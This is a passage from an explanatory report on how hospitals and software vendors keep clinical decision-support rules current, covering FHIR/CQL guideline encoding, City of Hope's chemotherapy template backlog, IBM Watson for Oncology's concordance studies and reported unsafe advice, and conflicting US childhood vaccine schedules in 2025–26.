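If every hospital encodes a guideline for itself, each must repeat the work when the guideline changes. Newer standards are meant to let one organization write the rules and many hospitals run them. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) gives patient data, such as prescriptions and diagnoses, the same structure in different record systems. The organization writes rules about those data in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), and a program called a compiler converts them into a form that compatible systems can run.

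Chen, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, tried this with 39 measures of hospital quality, such as how often patients get overlapping prescriptions. All 39 gave the expected results on invented patients. The team then ran 20 of them on the records of 88 real patients, and the totals for all 20 matched those from a separate program written in another language.

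This shows that the CQL code did what its developers intended, but not that they interpreted the official definitions correctly, because both programs used the same interpretation, which departed from those definitions in places. The team also found that when a file began with a certain invisible character, the compiler produced no rule but still reported success. Chen and colleagues note that evidence of validated CQL systems in routine use is still limited.

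A FHIR guideline package goes further by describing which patients a recommendation applies to and what clinicians should do for them. *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* describes a German design in which the medical society that publishes a guideline also supplies each update as a FHIR package. The hospital's software turns the update into rules without changes to its own code, if the hospital's records contain the necessary data. Under this design, the palivizumab update would not have needed a local programmer, though someone would still have had to test the result.

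Such packages are not yet common. Four of the 24 studies reviewed in *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement* used FHIR to represent guidelines or care pathways. *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine* reports that a FHIR format could fully represent Germany's quality measures for intensive care, but the FHIR versions had not yet been tried in working hospital systems.

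The World Health Organization (WHO) started its SMART Guidelines programme in 2021 for countries that are building or upgrading their record systems. For each topic, such as antenatal care or HIV, it publishes a kit with a list of data items, decision tables and software requirements. *Localizing WHO SMART guidelines-Digital Adaptation Kits (DAKs) for country impact* (Muliokela, Nkangu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia adapted the kits. A national team compares each item with local practice, then adopts, modifies or removes it, adds anything missing, and records its decisions in a log. Cameroon, for example, added data on malaria to its antenatal care kit.

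A country could later use that log to see which of its local changes a WHO revision affects, but making the log takes a lot of work because the kits contain so many data items. Cameroon also had no comprehensive national guidance on antenatal care to compare with the kit, so its team relied on clinic registers and interviews. Studies of whether the kits improve care are still under way in Ethiopia and Ghana.

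*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, published in October 2026, found no validated system that covered every step in a working guideline programme, from finding new evidence to producing computable recommendations. It also found very little evidence on safety or cost-effectiveness. Philadelphia's method is older and serves only one hospital network, but it has been used for a real revision with a deadline.

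### When the whole rule had to go

The 2014 advice was still in place in 2023, when a better drug, nirsevimab, arrived. A single dose of this longer-acting antibody protects a baby for a whole season. A similar drug, clesrovimab, followed in 2025. By that September, the American Academy of Pediatrics no longer recommended palivizumab for anyone. Palivizumab's manufacturer, Sobi, had told insurers in August, in *SYNAGIS TO BE VOLUNTARILY DISCONTINUED*, that it would stop selling the drug in the United States on December 31, 2025.

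Links to the guideline's text would help a hospital find and delete the palivizumab code and any copies in database queries, order sets and default doses, but would help much less with writing the replacement. The 2014 revision mostly tightened conditions that the software already checked. The new advice is to give an antibody to every baby under eight months who is in or entering a first RSV season, unless the mother's vaccination during pregnancy already protects the baby. The software therefore needs the mother's vaccination history, which may not be in the baby's record. Michel and colleagues had warned that some revisions would require unexpected changes to the data a rule uses.

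If a hospital forgot to retire the old rule, reminders to order palivizumab would be a nuisance, but the pharmacy would soon point out that the drug was unavailable. Sutton and colleagues describe a similar problem in software that prompts orders for supplies that have run out. More seriously, the old rule would classify most healthy babies as "not eligible". That was correct when only high-risk children received an antibody, but a nurse who saw it now might send a baby home without one.

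The hospital also has to choose when to switch the rule off. The last day of sales fell in the middle of the RSV season, which starts in October for the newer antibodies. A hospital that waited until that last day would have spent three months recommending a drug the Academy had already dropped. The right date differs between countries. In Canada, *Discontinuation report SYNAGIS* lists a 50-milligram version as still on the market, with withdrawal expected in January 2030.

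The advice on the newer antibodies has already changed too. In September 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) widened the group of high-risk children who should be immunized in their second season to include all children born before 32 weeks, whether or not they have needed medication or other support. A hospital that had carried over the treatment requirement from the 2014 palivizumab rule would now have to remove it for these children.

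## Cancer treatment orders at City of Hope, and Watson for Oncology

The statements on palivizumab came out five years apart, in 2009 and 2014, but the main American guideline on lung cancer reached its eleventh version for 2024 alone, according to OncLive.

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of 33 American cancer centres, publishes that guideline and 90 others. In NCCN's *Want to Stay Current on Latest in Cancer Prevention and Treatment?* (2026), its chief executive says that updates appear "every single week, and often most days of the week". This covers all of NCCN's products, so the treatment advice itself changes less often. The last yearly total NCCN announced for guidelines alone seems to be 150 updates in 2017, or about three a week, which was a record at the time (NCCN, 2018). NCCN's *The Room Where It Happens* (2025) explains that each panel meets at least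 once a year and holds extra meetings when the FDA approves a drug or results come out from an important trial.

A guideline revision can change which treatments a patient should get and in what order. Doherty (2025) reported that in November 2025 NCCN made datopatamab deruxtecan a preferred second treatment for lung cancers with an EGFR mutation that have grown despite osimertinib plus chemotherapy. After any other preferred first treatment, the drug comes third. To apply this advice, software needs the type of cancer, the genetic test result, every earlier treatment, and whether the cancer has progressed. Doctors often record the last two only in their notes.

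Panels also remove drugs from guidelines. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, which European urologists dropped from their 2025 guideline after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, the main type of bladder cancer. An old order for it could still go through because hospitals stock the drug for breast cancer, whereas an old palivizumab order would fail because that drug is no longer on sale.

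NCCN's guideline on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, went through 50 versions between 2000 and 2021 and grew from 11 pages to 104, according to *The lifecycle and evolution of new regimens*. New regimens (sets of drugs with doses and a schedule) took a median of 15 months to enter the guideline after their results were first published or presented. A hospital then needs more time to turn the regimen into an order.

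### Choosing a treatment and ordering it

NCCN guidelines usually list several acceptable regimens. Matt Kalaycio, who chairs NCCN's board, calls the guidelines "purposely non-specific" in Cleveland Clinic's *From Evidence to Practice*. Many cancer centres therefore use a second product, called a treatment pathway, to narrow the list.

City of Hope, a cancer centre based near Los Angeles, uses pathway software called ClinicalPath. The doctor enters details of the cancer and first sees any clinical trials open to the patient. If none is suitable, the software shows the standard treatments, arranged by effectiveness, side effects and cost. The doctor picks one and opens its template in the electronic health record. The template contains the drugs and doses, blood tests, anti-nausea drugs, nursing instructions, and rules for delaying or reducing treatment.

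ClinicalPath's publisher updates the pathways every three months, and City of Hope doctors sit on most of its committees. But City of Hope has to build the templates itself. NCCN sells ready-made templates, but each hospital still has to adapt them to its drug list, billing codes and insurers. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2025, describes what happened when the templates fell behind.

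In 2024 City of Hope had no template for 326 of the regimens in the pathways, about half of the total. Clinicians had also asked for 71 updates, which brought the backlog to about 400. Doctors used only 36 of the 326 regimens at least once every four weeks, and used 126 rarely or never.

Doctors also differ in how much they use the pathways. City of Hope wants them to record at least 80% of their treatment decisions in the pathways and pays them for doing so, whichever treatment they choose. The share they record ranges from 30% to 100% across its sites. Community doctors who see many kinds of cancer consult the pathways routinely, while specialists in one or two cancers already know the options.

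### How long the backlog would take

City of Hope based its estimates partly on a project from 2022. Over six months, two analysts spent 1,248 hours building 133 templates, an average of about 9.4 hours per template. Most were for oral cancer drugs. By the end, 84 templates for oral drugs and 25 others were in use. The team had also decided that ten of the 106 oral regimens on its original list were no longer necessary.

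At 9.4 hours each, 400 templates would take about 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of work for one full-time analyst. But City of Hope also expects to need 15 to 18 templates a month for new regimens, and the two analysts built about 22 a month. At that pace, the backlog would shrink by only four to seven templates a month and take another five to eight years to clear.

The 9.4 hours also exclude the work of the doctors and pharmacists who supply the medical content, the doctor, nurse and pharmacist who check the finished template, and the committee that approves it. The figure is an average over all 133 templates, although only 109 had gone live. Dividing the same hours by 109 gives 11.4 hours per live template.

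City of Hope later estimated that a new template takes 6.5 analyst hours and four pharmacist hours, about as much work as the whole palivizumab update in Philadelphia. It also estimated the hours needed each year after the backlog is cleared.

| Yearly task | Templates | Pharmacist hours | Analyst hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build new templates | 220 | 880 | 1,430 | 2,310 |
| Make requested changes | 200 | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |
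| Review existing templates | 750 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Reviewing old templates takes more time than building new ones, even though each old template is reviewed only every two years. A hospital that budgets only for new templates would leave out nearly two-thirds of the work. City of Hope estimated the cost of catching up at $1.9 million over 14 months, and the cost of maintenance after that at $1.1 million a year.

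### More than 157 antiemetic regimens

Chemotherapy drugs differ in how much nausea they cause, so each template needs the right anti-nausea drugs. When City of Hope adopted its current record system in 2017, it standardized these drugs into 52 sets, half of them mainly oral and half mainly intravenous. In 2020 it updated the sets to match new NCCN advice, which moved higher doses of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin from the moderate-risk group to the high-risk group.

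Two years later, a search of the system found more than 157 antiemetic regimens. Individual doctors had asked different programmers for their own versions, and no central group reviewed the requests. When the advice on nausea next changes, staff will have three times as many regimens to find and correct. A patient's antiemetics can also depend on which doctor's version the template contains.

In September 2023, City of Hope appointed a medical director to run a programme for pathways and templates, and hired a pharmacist for it that December. A governance committee first met in November 2024 and now meets every quarter. A team for each disease works under the committee, deciding which templates to build first, supplying their content, checking them and reviewing them every two years. The programme cut the number of antiemetic regimens to 47.

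The 47 are still nearly twice as many as are medically necessary, because doctors insisted on an oral and an intravenous version for every template. Staff will add them to existing templates when each comes up for review, or sooner if they have time. Some patients could therefore get the old antiemetics two years after City of Hope approved the new ones. If every template drew its antiemetics from one shared list, staff could correct them all at once, although a mistake in that list would also reach every patient.

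### Old templates at other cancer centres

Thomas Jefferson University's cancer centre in Philadelphia had similar trouble. *Oncology Treatment Plan Updates in EPIC-Beacon* (DiMarco, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the centre had not formally reviewed its templates since changing record systems in 2017. The abstract describes many inconsistencies between cancer types. City of Hope's paper adds results from the Jefferson team's presentation. The centre had 1,036 templates to review, and 311 (83%) of the first 375, which covered five types of cancer, needed updating.

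City of Hope also cites an older audit by US Oncology, a large network of cancer practices, which found that 51 of its 511 templates could be removed or merged with others and that the remaining 460 all needed edits. According to the original report, *Creating a process to standardize regimen order sets* (Busby, Sheth and colleagues, 2011), all 460 had administrative changes. Three-quarters got a new title, 31% got updated references, 14% had changes to the treatment cycle, and 13%, or about 60 templates, had a dose updated. The edits don't mean that every template was unsafe, but about 60 with outdated or wrong doses would still be serious, since each could affect many patients. The Jefferson count may also mix trivial and dangerous faults, so its 83% should not be read as an error rate.

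US Oncology's practices shared one library, so a single correction could reach all of them. The library has continued to change. Ontada's *iKnowMed Generation 2* (2022), a set of February release notes, lists new regimens for breast cancer and lymphoma and updates that followed a committee vote.

Regular review also used to be rare at cancer centres in Ontario. MDedge describes a study of mistakes made when these centres turned published regimens into electronic orders. Before the study, only 6% of the 33 centres had an established process for reviewing their regimens, but now all of them do.

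### Orders built by hand

When a template is missing, a doctor or pharmacist builds the order by hand. City of Hope's staff order about 35,500 courses of cancer treatment a year, and they built or altered 7,500 of them (21%) by hand. One pharmacist built the same myeloma regimen separately for ten patients in a few months, because an order built for one patient can't be reused for another.

Someone building an order by hand for a waiting patient concentrates on the cancer drugs. City of Hope found that these orders did not always include the standard antiemetics, the emergency medicines for a bad reaction, or the visit where a nurse teaches the patient what to watch for. The gap between an effective dose of chemotherapy and a toxic one is often small, and staff are less likely to notice a mistake in a regimen they seldom see. Older studies found errors in 5% to 15% of paper chemotherapy orders.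 In one hospital, computerized ordering cut the rate from 3.34% to 0.40%. Hand-built orders are also entered on a computer, but they lose some of that protection because nobody has checked their contents in advance.

City of Hope's case for more staff rests largely on the time that templates would save, which is hard to estimate. The team estimated from the record system's data that pharmacists spent 36 to 59 hours a month building and editing orders, but the pharmacists it surveyed reported about 40 hours a day, or 800 a month. The survey covered more sites, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

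Saving time also can't justify every template. Building an order by hand takes 5 to 40 minutes, while a proper template takes about 10.5 hours of pharmacist and analyst time. Even if every order took 40 minutes by hand, staff would have to use a template 16 times before it saved any time. The pharmacist's ten myeloma orders would have taken less than seven hours to build by hand. For a regimen that doctors order once a year, the reason to build a template is safety. City of Hope's team also makes this argument, and warns against building templates only for popular regimens.

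### IBM automates the choice

A pathway leaves the doctor to pick from a short list. IBM's Watson for Oncology went further by assessing the treatment options for each patient. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) describes how it sorted them into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, so its advice reflected how one leading American hospital treated cancer.

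Researchers mostly tested Watson by measuring how often it agreed with local doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from three countries.

| Country | Breast cancer | Lung cancer | Bowel cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81% (colon), 92.7% (rectal) |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% |
| China | 79% | 96.9% | 89.1% (stage II colon) |

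In a larger Thai study of 590 cases, overall agreement was about 80%, but among the cases reviewed after treatment it ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. Differences from regional guidelines explained much of the disagreement in Thailand, while cost was the main reason in the Chinese study of breast and lung cancer. A doctor who rejects a drug because the patient can't afford it has not made a mistake, even if the New York specialists who prefer that drug are right about its effectiveness.

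Agreement was lower for advanced lung cancer in Beijing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, found that Watson agreed with the treatment given in 121 of 165 cases (73.3%). Some Chinese patients received drugs such as icotinib, which is not approved in the United States. Timing may also have lowered agreement, because the patients were treated between 2014 and 2018 and the researchers compared their treatment with the advice of a later version of Watson. A doctor who followed the best advice of 2014 could count as disagreeing because the standard had since changed.

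These studies defined agreement generously, which made high rates easier to reach. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which covers nine studies and 2,463 patients, counted Watson as agreeing with the doctors if their choice was in either of its top two categories. The rates also don't show whether patients did better, or who was right when Watson and the doctors disagreed, and a system that gave dangerous advice in one case in 50 could still reach 95% agreement.

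Simpler software did about as well in some studies. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a breast cancer system called MATE that reached 93.2%. A rule-based system for lung cancer matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, and in 79% if partial matches counted. The studies involved different patients and definitions, so we can't use them to rank the products, but they give little sign that Watson's more elaborate approach produced better advice. IBM employees also helped write some of the research on Watson, including *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study at a Bangkok hospital.

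### The internal documents

The reports of unsafe advice come from journalists. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT described slides that Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at IBM Watson Health, had presented a year earlier. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and raised serious questions about how IBM built the product's content. They also included a quote from a doctor at a Florida hospital who had complained to IBM about the product in crude terms.

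Gizmodo retold one example in which Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warned of severe or fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the suggestion was part of a test and that no real patient had received the advice. The warning was years old, so the mistake had nothing to do with changing guidelines. An ordinary alert that checked for bleeding before allowing bevacizumab could have caught it.

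According to the slides, the problem was how Watson had been trained. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* says that IBM's engineers and the New York doctors had used a few invented cases and the opinions of a few specialists. IBM maintained that the recommendations drew on real patients' data and said that 230 hospitals used the product, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

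IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" and that Watson now covered 13 cancers. Fortune also said that no patients had been harmed, while Healthcare Dive said only that none had died. The slides were a year old by then, so IBM may have fixed some of the faults. The high agreement rates in India and China, which users could cite in Watson's defense, don't contradict the slides, because software's advice can match doctors' choices for most patients and still be dangerous for a few.

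### Keeping Watson current

A good reason to train on invented cases is that many of the treatment decisions in real records are out of date, since a new cancer drug can become the preferred treatment within months. Specialists can write invented cases with today's best answers, but they have to rewrite them when those answers change.

This makes updating harder than it was in Philadelphia, where a programmer could search the palivizumab code for the guideline's words. Software that has learned from specialists' answers may have no single line to correct. When a new lung cancer drug arrives, the specialists have to work out which training cases it affects and change the answers. Engineers then have to retrain the software and check that its advice on other patients hasn't changed by accident. Hospitals abroad also need the advice checked against their own guidelines and the drugs they can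 get.

IBM said in 2018 that it had released 11 software updates in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines. That is a serious effort for 13 cancers, but NCCN updated its guidelines 150 times in 2017. IBM later stopped selling Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. NCCN has since opened its guidelines to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, which can show the relevant part of the guideline with its answer.

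## Vaccine reminders in the United States when two schedules conflict

For decades, American clinics and software companies worked from a single childhood vaccine schedule, published by the CDC. Since 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics has published its own, and in January 2026 the two schedules differed on which vaccines every child should get. In cancer care, NCCN revises its guidelines almost every week, but American cancer centres rarely have to decide whose guidelines to follow.

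### How software works out the next dose

Vaccine-forecasting software reads a child's vaccination history and works out which vaccines the child needs next and when. It runs in electronic health records and in immunization registries, the databases where states and some cities collect vaccination records. *From Complexity to Clarity*, a short guide from the American Immunization Registry Association (AIRA), divides the work into two steps. Evaluation checks whether the child got each past dose at an acceptable age and interval. Forecasting then calculates the next doses.

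Suppose a girl was born on September 10, 2025, and her doctor opens her record on October 1, 2026. Here is how the software would handle two of her vaccines.

| Vaccine | Date given | Evaluation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | September 7, 2026 | Valid | Second dose at age four, from September 10, 2029 |
| Chickenpox (varicella) | September 21, 2026 | Invalid | Repeat on or after October 19, 2026 |

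The girl got her MMR dose three days before the minimum age of 12 months. The rules allow four days' grace, so the dose counts. If she had come in two days earlier, she would need another. Both vaccines contain live, weakened viruses, and children should get two live vaccines either on the same day or at least 28 days apart. She got the second 14 days after the first, so the software rejects it and adds 28 days to September 21 to find the earliest date for a repeat.

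Each step in forecasting is arithmetic on dates, which a tester can check with a calendar. Forecasting resembles the insulin rule in that respect, but it has many more branches, some of them obscure. HLN Consulting, a health software company, maintains the Immunization Calculation Engine, a widely available open-source forecaster. The October entry in its *Release Notes* (2026) corrects the result for patients who got one brand of meningitis B vaccine before October 25, 2024, and then, less than a month later, a dose of an unrecorded brand.

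### From the advisory committee to the clinic

The ages and intervals traditionally came from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that has advised the federal government since 1964. *Importance of Clinical Decision Support (CDS)* (Coyle, 2026), from the registry association, describes the process. The committee made a recommendation, the CDC published it in the national schedule, and a CDC project translated it into technical rules. Programmers then built those rules into registries and health records, where clinicians saw the result.

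The CDC started the translation project because separate translations had given different answers. The committee published its changes only in clinical language, and each software team interpreted them largely on its own. According to CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)*, the results often varied between programs and did not always match what vaccine experts expected.

The shared rules have three parts. The 151-page logic specification describes how to evaluate and forecast any vaccine. The data tables list each vaccine's values, such as minimum ages and intervals. The test cases are invented patients with the correct answers, one set for healthy people and another for people with conditions that change what they need. For the girl's MMR, the software follows the logic specification by comparing her age with the minimum, using the 12 months and four days' grace from the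 data tables. A test case could confirm that a dose on September 7 passes and one on September 5 fails.

The values are separate from the logic, so a programmer can often update a schedule by replacing the tables. The logic specification has stayed at version 4.6 since December 2024, throughout the dispute over the schedule.

### How the schedules came apart

The split between the CDC's vaccine schedule and the American Academy of Pediatrics' schedule began with COVID-19. On May 27, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID-19 vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women. For children, the CDC moved the vaccine from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making", which means that doctors no longer give it by default and instead decide with the parents for each child. The Academy then stopped endorsing the CDC's schedule.

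In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the advisory committee and began appointing new ones. The Academy and other medical groups sued in July. On August 19 the Academy published its own schedule, which recommended the COVID-19 vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. In September the new committee voted to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision for adults as well as children. In December it voted to do the same for hepatitis B vaccination of babies whose mothers test negative. Brian Murphy, the federal judge hearing the lawsuit, sets out most of this history in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

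On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. It no longer recommended vaccines against rotavirus, flu, hepatitis A and B, and meningococcal disease routinely for every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept these vaccines as routine in its 2026 schedule, published on January 26. That schedule recommended routine protection against 18 diseases, much as the CDC had done in November 2024. Twelve other professional organizations and about 28 states endorsed it.

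The administration defends its case by comparing the United States with other wealthy countries. A health department assessment found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them, and more than twice as many doses as some European countries. It also found that most of these countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates. The government's lawyers told Murphy that the aim was to rebuild trust and so raise uptake of the vaccines that all these countries recommend, such as the measles vaccine.

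The Academy and its allies argued that the government had bypassed the experts whom Congress expected it to consult, and that fewer vaccinations would put children at risk. Murphy found their evidence on the risk persuasive and noted that the government had done little to answer it directly. A shorter list could in principle persuade some reluctant parents to vaccinate against measles, but that gain would have to be weighed against more cases of the diseases whose vaccines were no longer routine.

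### The court's hold and the August order

On March 16 Murphy put on hold the January cuts, the appointments of 13 committee members, and every vote the new committee had taken. His reasoning on the January cuts was mostly about procedure. Several laws tie insurance coverage and public vaccine programmes to the committee's recommendations, so he concluded that the CDC could not change the schedule without consulting the committee. The ruling was preliminary, and he called the question of irreparable harm close.

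The government had warned that returning to the old schedule would cause "whiplash", which would be worse if the government later won the case. Murphy replied that the government's own unlawful action had probably caused the whiplash. Software teams now had to work out which rules to restore.

The order did not suspend Kennedy's May 2025 directive on COVID-19. COVID-19 vaccination of healthy children therefore appears to have remained an individual decision in the federal schedule, while the Academy still recommended it for everyone under two.

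The government appealed only the hold on the appointments, not the hold on the January cuts, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). It complained in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At a hearing on October 6, the chief appeals judge said that Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was legally justified.

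President Trump meanwhile issued two executive orders. The first, in May, told the CDC and the committee to review the January assessment and take steps to update the schedule, CBS News reported. The committee could not meet, so the second order, on August 10, set out the administration's preferred list directly. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) lists 11 diseases that all children should be vaccinated against. It puts the other vaccines in the same two categories as in January: those for high-risk groups and those left to individual decision.

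The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) warned reporters that the order, which looks like a new national schedule, did not change the existing one. Only the CDC's director can change it, after an open meeting of the committee. Fierce Pharma's *Trump signs executive order to overhaul pediatric vaccine recommendations* quotes Andrew Racine, the Academy's president, as saying that the order was not based on "gold-standard science" and would cause confusion.

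Georgetown Law's page tracking *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* listed no decision from the appeals court in late October. The government accepted the hold on the January cuts for now, so it should still apply in December, whatever the appeals court decides about the committee's members. The hold lasts until Murphy rules on the case itself or lifts it.

### What the CDC's files contained

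The CDC seems never to have released data tables containing the January cuts, so a clinic that relied on the agency's technical files would probably have missed changes that a clinic following the news would have seen. In July 2026 the CDC's page still listed version 4.64 of the tables, from November 2025. The next release, in August, was numbered 4.65, which suggests that there was no version in between.

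| Period in 2026 | Federal schedule | CDC's data tables |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 to March 16 | 11 routine vaccines | Version 4.64, written before the cuts |
| March 16 to August | January cuts and the new committee's votes on hold | Version 4.64, with some of those votes still included |
| From August | Same | Version 4.65, with changes to flu and MMRV rules reversed |

(MMRV is a combined vaccine that adds chickenpox to MMR.)

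For the first ten weeks, the tables lagged behind the official schedule. After March 16, they matched it again on most of the vaccines that the CDC had cut, although nobody had edited them. But they also included flu and MMRV changes that the court had just put on hold, and the CDC took about five months to remove those changes.

A hospital that updated its own rules in January would have had to reverse the change in March. This would have been easy if it had kept the earlier version, but a hospital whose software overwrites old rules might have had to rebuild them. In March the registry association said it would keep copies of the CDC's earlier tables on its website.

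The August tables also label each forecast as routine, high-risk or shared decision-making, so a registry can show parents which vaccines their child should get and which to discuss. These categories may change. On August 24 the health department asked for public comments on whether they were adequate and whether to add others, such as "recommended, but not during infancy", according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (2026). A category like that would need a new label and a new rule for when a child becomes overdue.

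### Tables for the other schedules

Hospitals that wanted to follow the Academy had no equivalent set of files. In September 2026, the registry association released a first set of data tables based on the recommendations of the Academy and three other medical societies. According to AIRA's *Clinical Decision Support*, these tables cover only flu, COVID-19 and RSV for the 2026–27 season. Programmers use them with the CDC's existing logic specification, but they come without test cases, so each software team has to write its own.

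The association probably started with these three because their recommendations change every season. The advisory committee had not met since Murphy's ruling, and the CDC's August tables kept the 2025–26 recommendations so that software could evaluate doses already given. Without another source, a forecaster would have had little guidance for the new season.

HLN Consulting had already chosen the sources for the default schedule that comes with its Immunization Calculation Engine. Its *Clinical Guidelines* lists the authority behind each group of vaccines, and an August 2026 copy shows when the company stopped using the CDC and its committee as a source.

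| Vaccines | CDC and its committee listed as a source |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Through the 2024–25 season |
| MMR | Through September 2025 |
| Hepatitis B | Through November 2025 |
| Hepatitis A, HPV, flu, meningococcal ACWY, meningococcal B, rotavirus, RSV | Through December 2025 |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis; Hib; mpox; pneumococcal; polio; chickenpox | Still listed |

For the vaccines in the first four rows, the engine follows the Academy and the American Academy of Family Physicians. All three bodies agree on those in the last row. HLN has not switched entirely from one schedule to another, and it continues to revise the engine's rules. Its September release took the rules for the new COVID-19 season from the two academies. Its October release shortened the interval between yellow fever and other live vaccines from 30 days to 28 to match the CDC's 2026 travel guide.

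By August the court had restored the CDC's earlier advice on most of the vaccines in the fourth row, but HLN's list still gave December 2025 as the end date. The outdated entry probably did not affect the engine's advice, since the Academy's schedule is close to the CDC's old one, but the list did not show that the two sources largely agreed again.

Choosing a source also did not prevent ordinary software errors. HLN's October release, 17 days after the September release, corrected an error in the new COVID-19 rules that could change how some patients' doses from the previous season were evaluated.

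### One child, two answers

Suppose the girl in the first example gets her repeat chickenpox vaccine on October 20, 2026, and has had every other vaccine for her age except the one for COVID-19. Two programs can read her record correctly and still produce different results. Software that follows the Academy lists her as overdue, because she is 13 months old and the Academy recommends the COVID-19 vaccine for all children under two. Software that follows the CDC treats that vaccine as something for her parents and doctor to discuss, and lists her as up to date if it counts only routine vaccines.

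During the ten weeks when the January schedule was in force, the two schedules had many more such differences, some of them easy to miss. Both listed the HPV vaccine, which prevents cervical and other cancers, as routine. But the CDC now recommended one dose at age 11 or 12, while the Academy recommended two between 9 and 12. A programmer who compared only the lists of routine vaccines would have missed that a child who had received one dose still needed a second under the Academy's schedule.

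A child can become too old for a vaccine before the old rule is restored. Babies must start the rotavirus vaccine before they are 15 weeks old. Suppose a boy was born on November 10, 2025. He reached two months, the usual age for the first dose, five days after the CDC made the vaccine an individual decision. If his parents put off deciding, the last day he could start was February 22. When the court restored the routine recommendation on March 16, he was 18 weeks old, and even correctly updated software could no longer recommend a first dose.

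The August order would cause more trouble for forecasters if the CDC adopted it in full. It recommends giving measles, mumps and rubella vaccines as three separate injections once these are available in the United States, and spreading all childhood vaccines over separate visits as far as feasible. The three would presumably be live vaccines, like the chickenpox vaccine, so all four would have to be given at least 28 days apart. A child who now gets all four at one visit on her first birthday would need four visits over 12 weeks, and each missed appointment would delay the rest. Software can calculate those dates, but not how many visits are "feasible" for a family, which Jennifer Layden, a former CDC official, called "an incredibly hard ask" in Parker (2026), *How to navigate conflicting childhood vaccine guidance*.

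Conflicting schedules also distort vaccination statistics. For example, two states might each have 95% of children with every vaccine on the shorter list and 85% with every vaccine on the longer one. If the first state uses the shorter list and the second uses the longer one, the first will report that 95% of its children are up to date and the second will report 85%, although the children are equally well protected. A health official who compared only these figures would wrongly conclude that the second state vaccinates fewer of its children.

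### Someone has to choose

The palivizumab update in Philadelphia took 11 hours because staff knew which document to follow. Links from the code to its source text would help a hospital find every rule based on the CDC's schedule, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to keep following that schedule. A hospital with a quick enough team could have adopted the January cuts within a day and reversed them within a day of the ruling. Whether that would have served children better than doing nothing depends on which schedule was right.

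Someone has to make that decision before a programmer can start. It may be the state, the hospital or the software company. A clinic that installs HLN's engine and keeps the default schedule has accepted HLN's choices for each vaccine, perhaps without discussing them. Clinicians tend not to change default doses, and a default schedule is harder to notice because it has no field on the screen.

There are good reasons to follow the CDC. Laws on insurance and public programmes refer to its advisory committee, its technical files come with test cases, and a shared national source keeps records comparable across states. Kennedy also warned in 2025 that doctors who depart from the CDC's list may lose federal protection against lawsuits over vaccine injuries. Murphy agreed that changes to the list affect liability but did not decide how much moving a vaccine to shared decision-making would affect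 it.

The Academy's schedule has been steadier, and its recommendations for the new season were available when the federal committee could not meet. But it covers only people up to age 18, so a registry that serves adults needs another source of recommendations for them. A hospital that follows the Academy's schedule must also check which vaccines insurers will pay for, although the health department said in January that vaccines recommended at the end of 2025 would remain covered.

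States face a further complication because they decide which vaccines children need for school, and some of their laws name the federal committee. In September a federal judge in California let a coalition of states pursue a separate challenge to the cuts. According to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*, the states argue that the changes could raise the cost of their health programmes and force them to adjust their laws.

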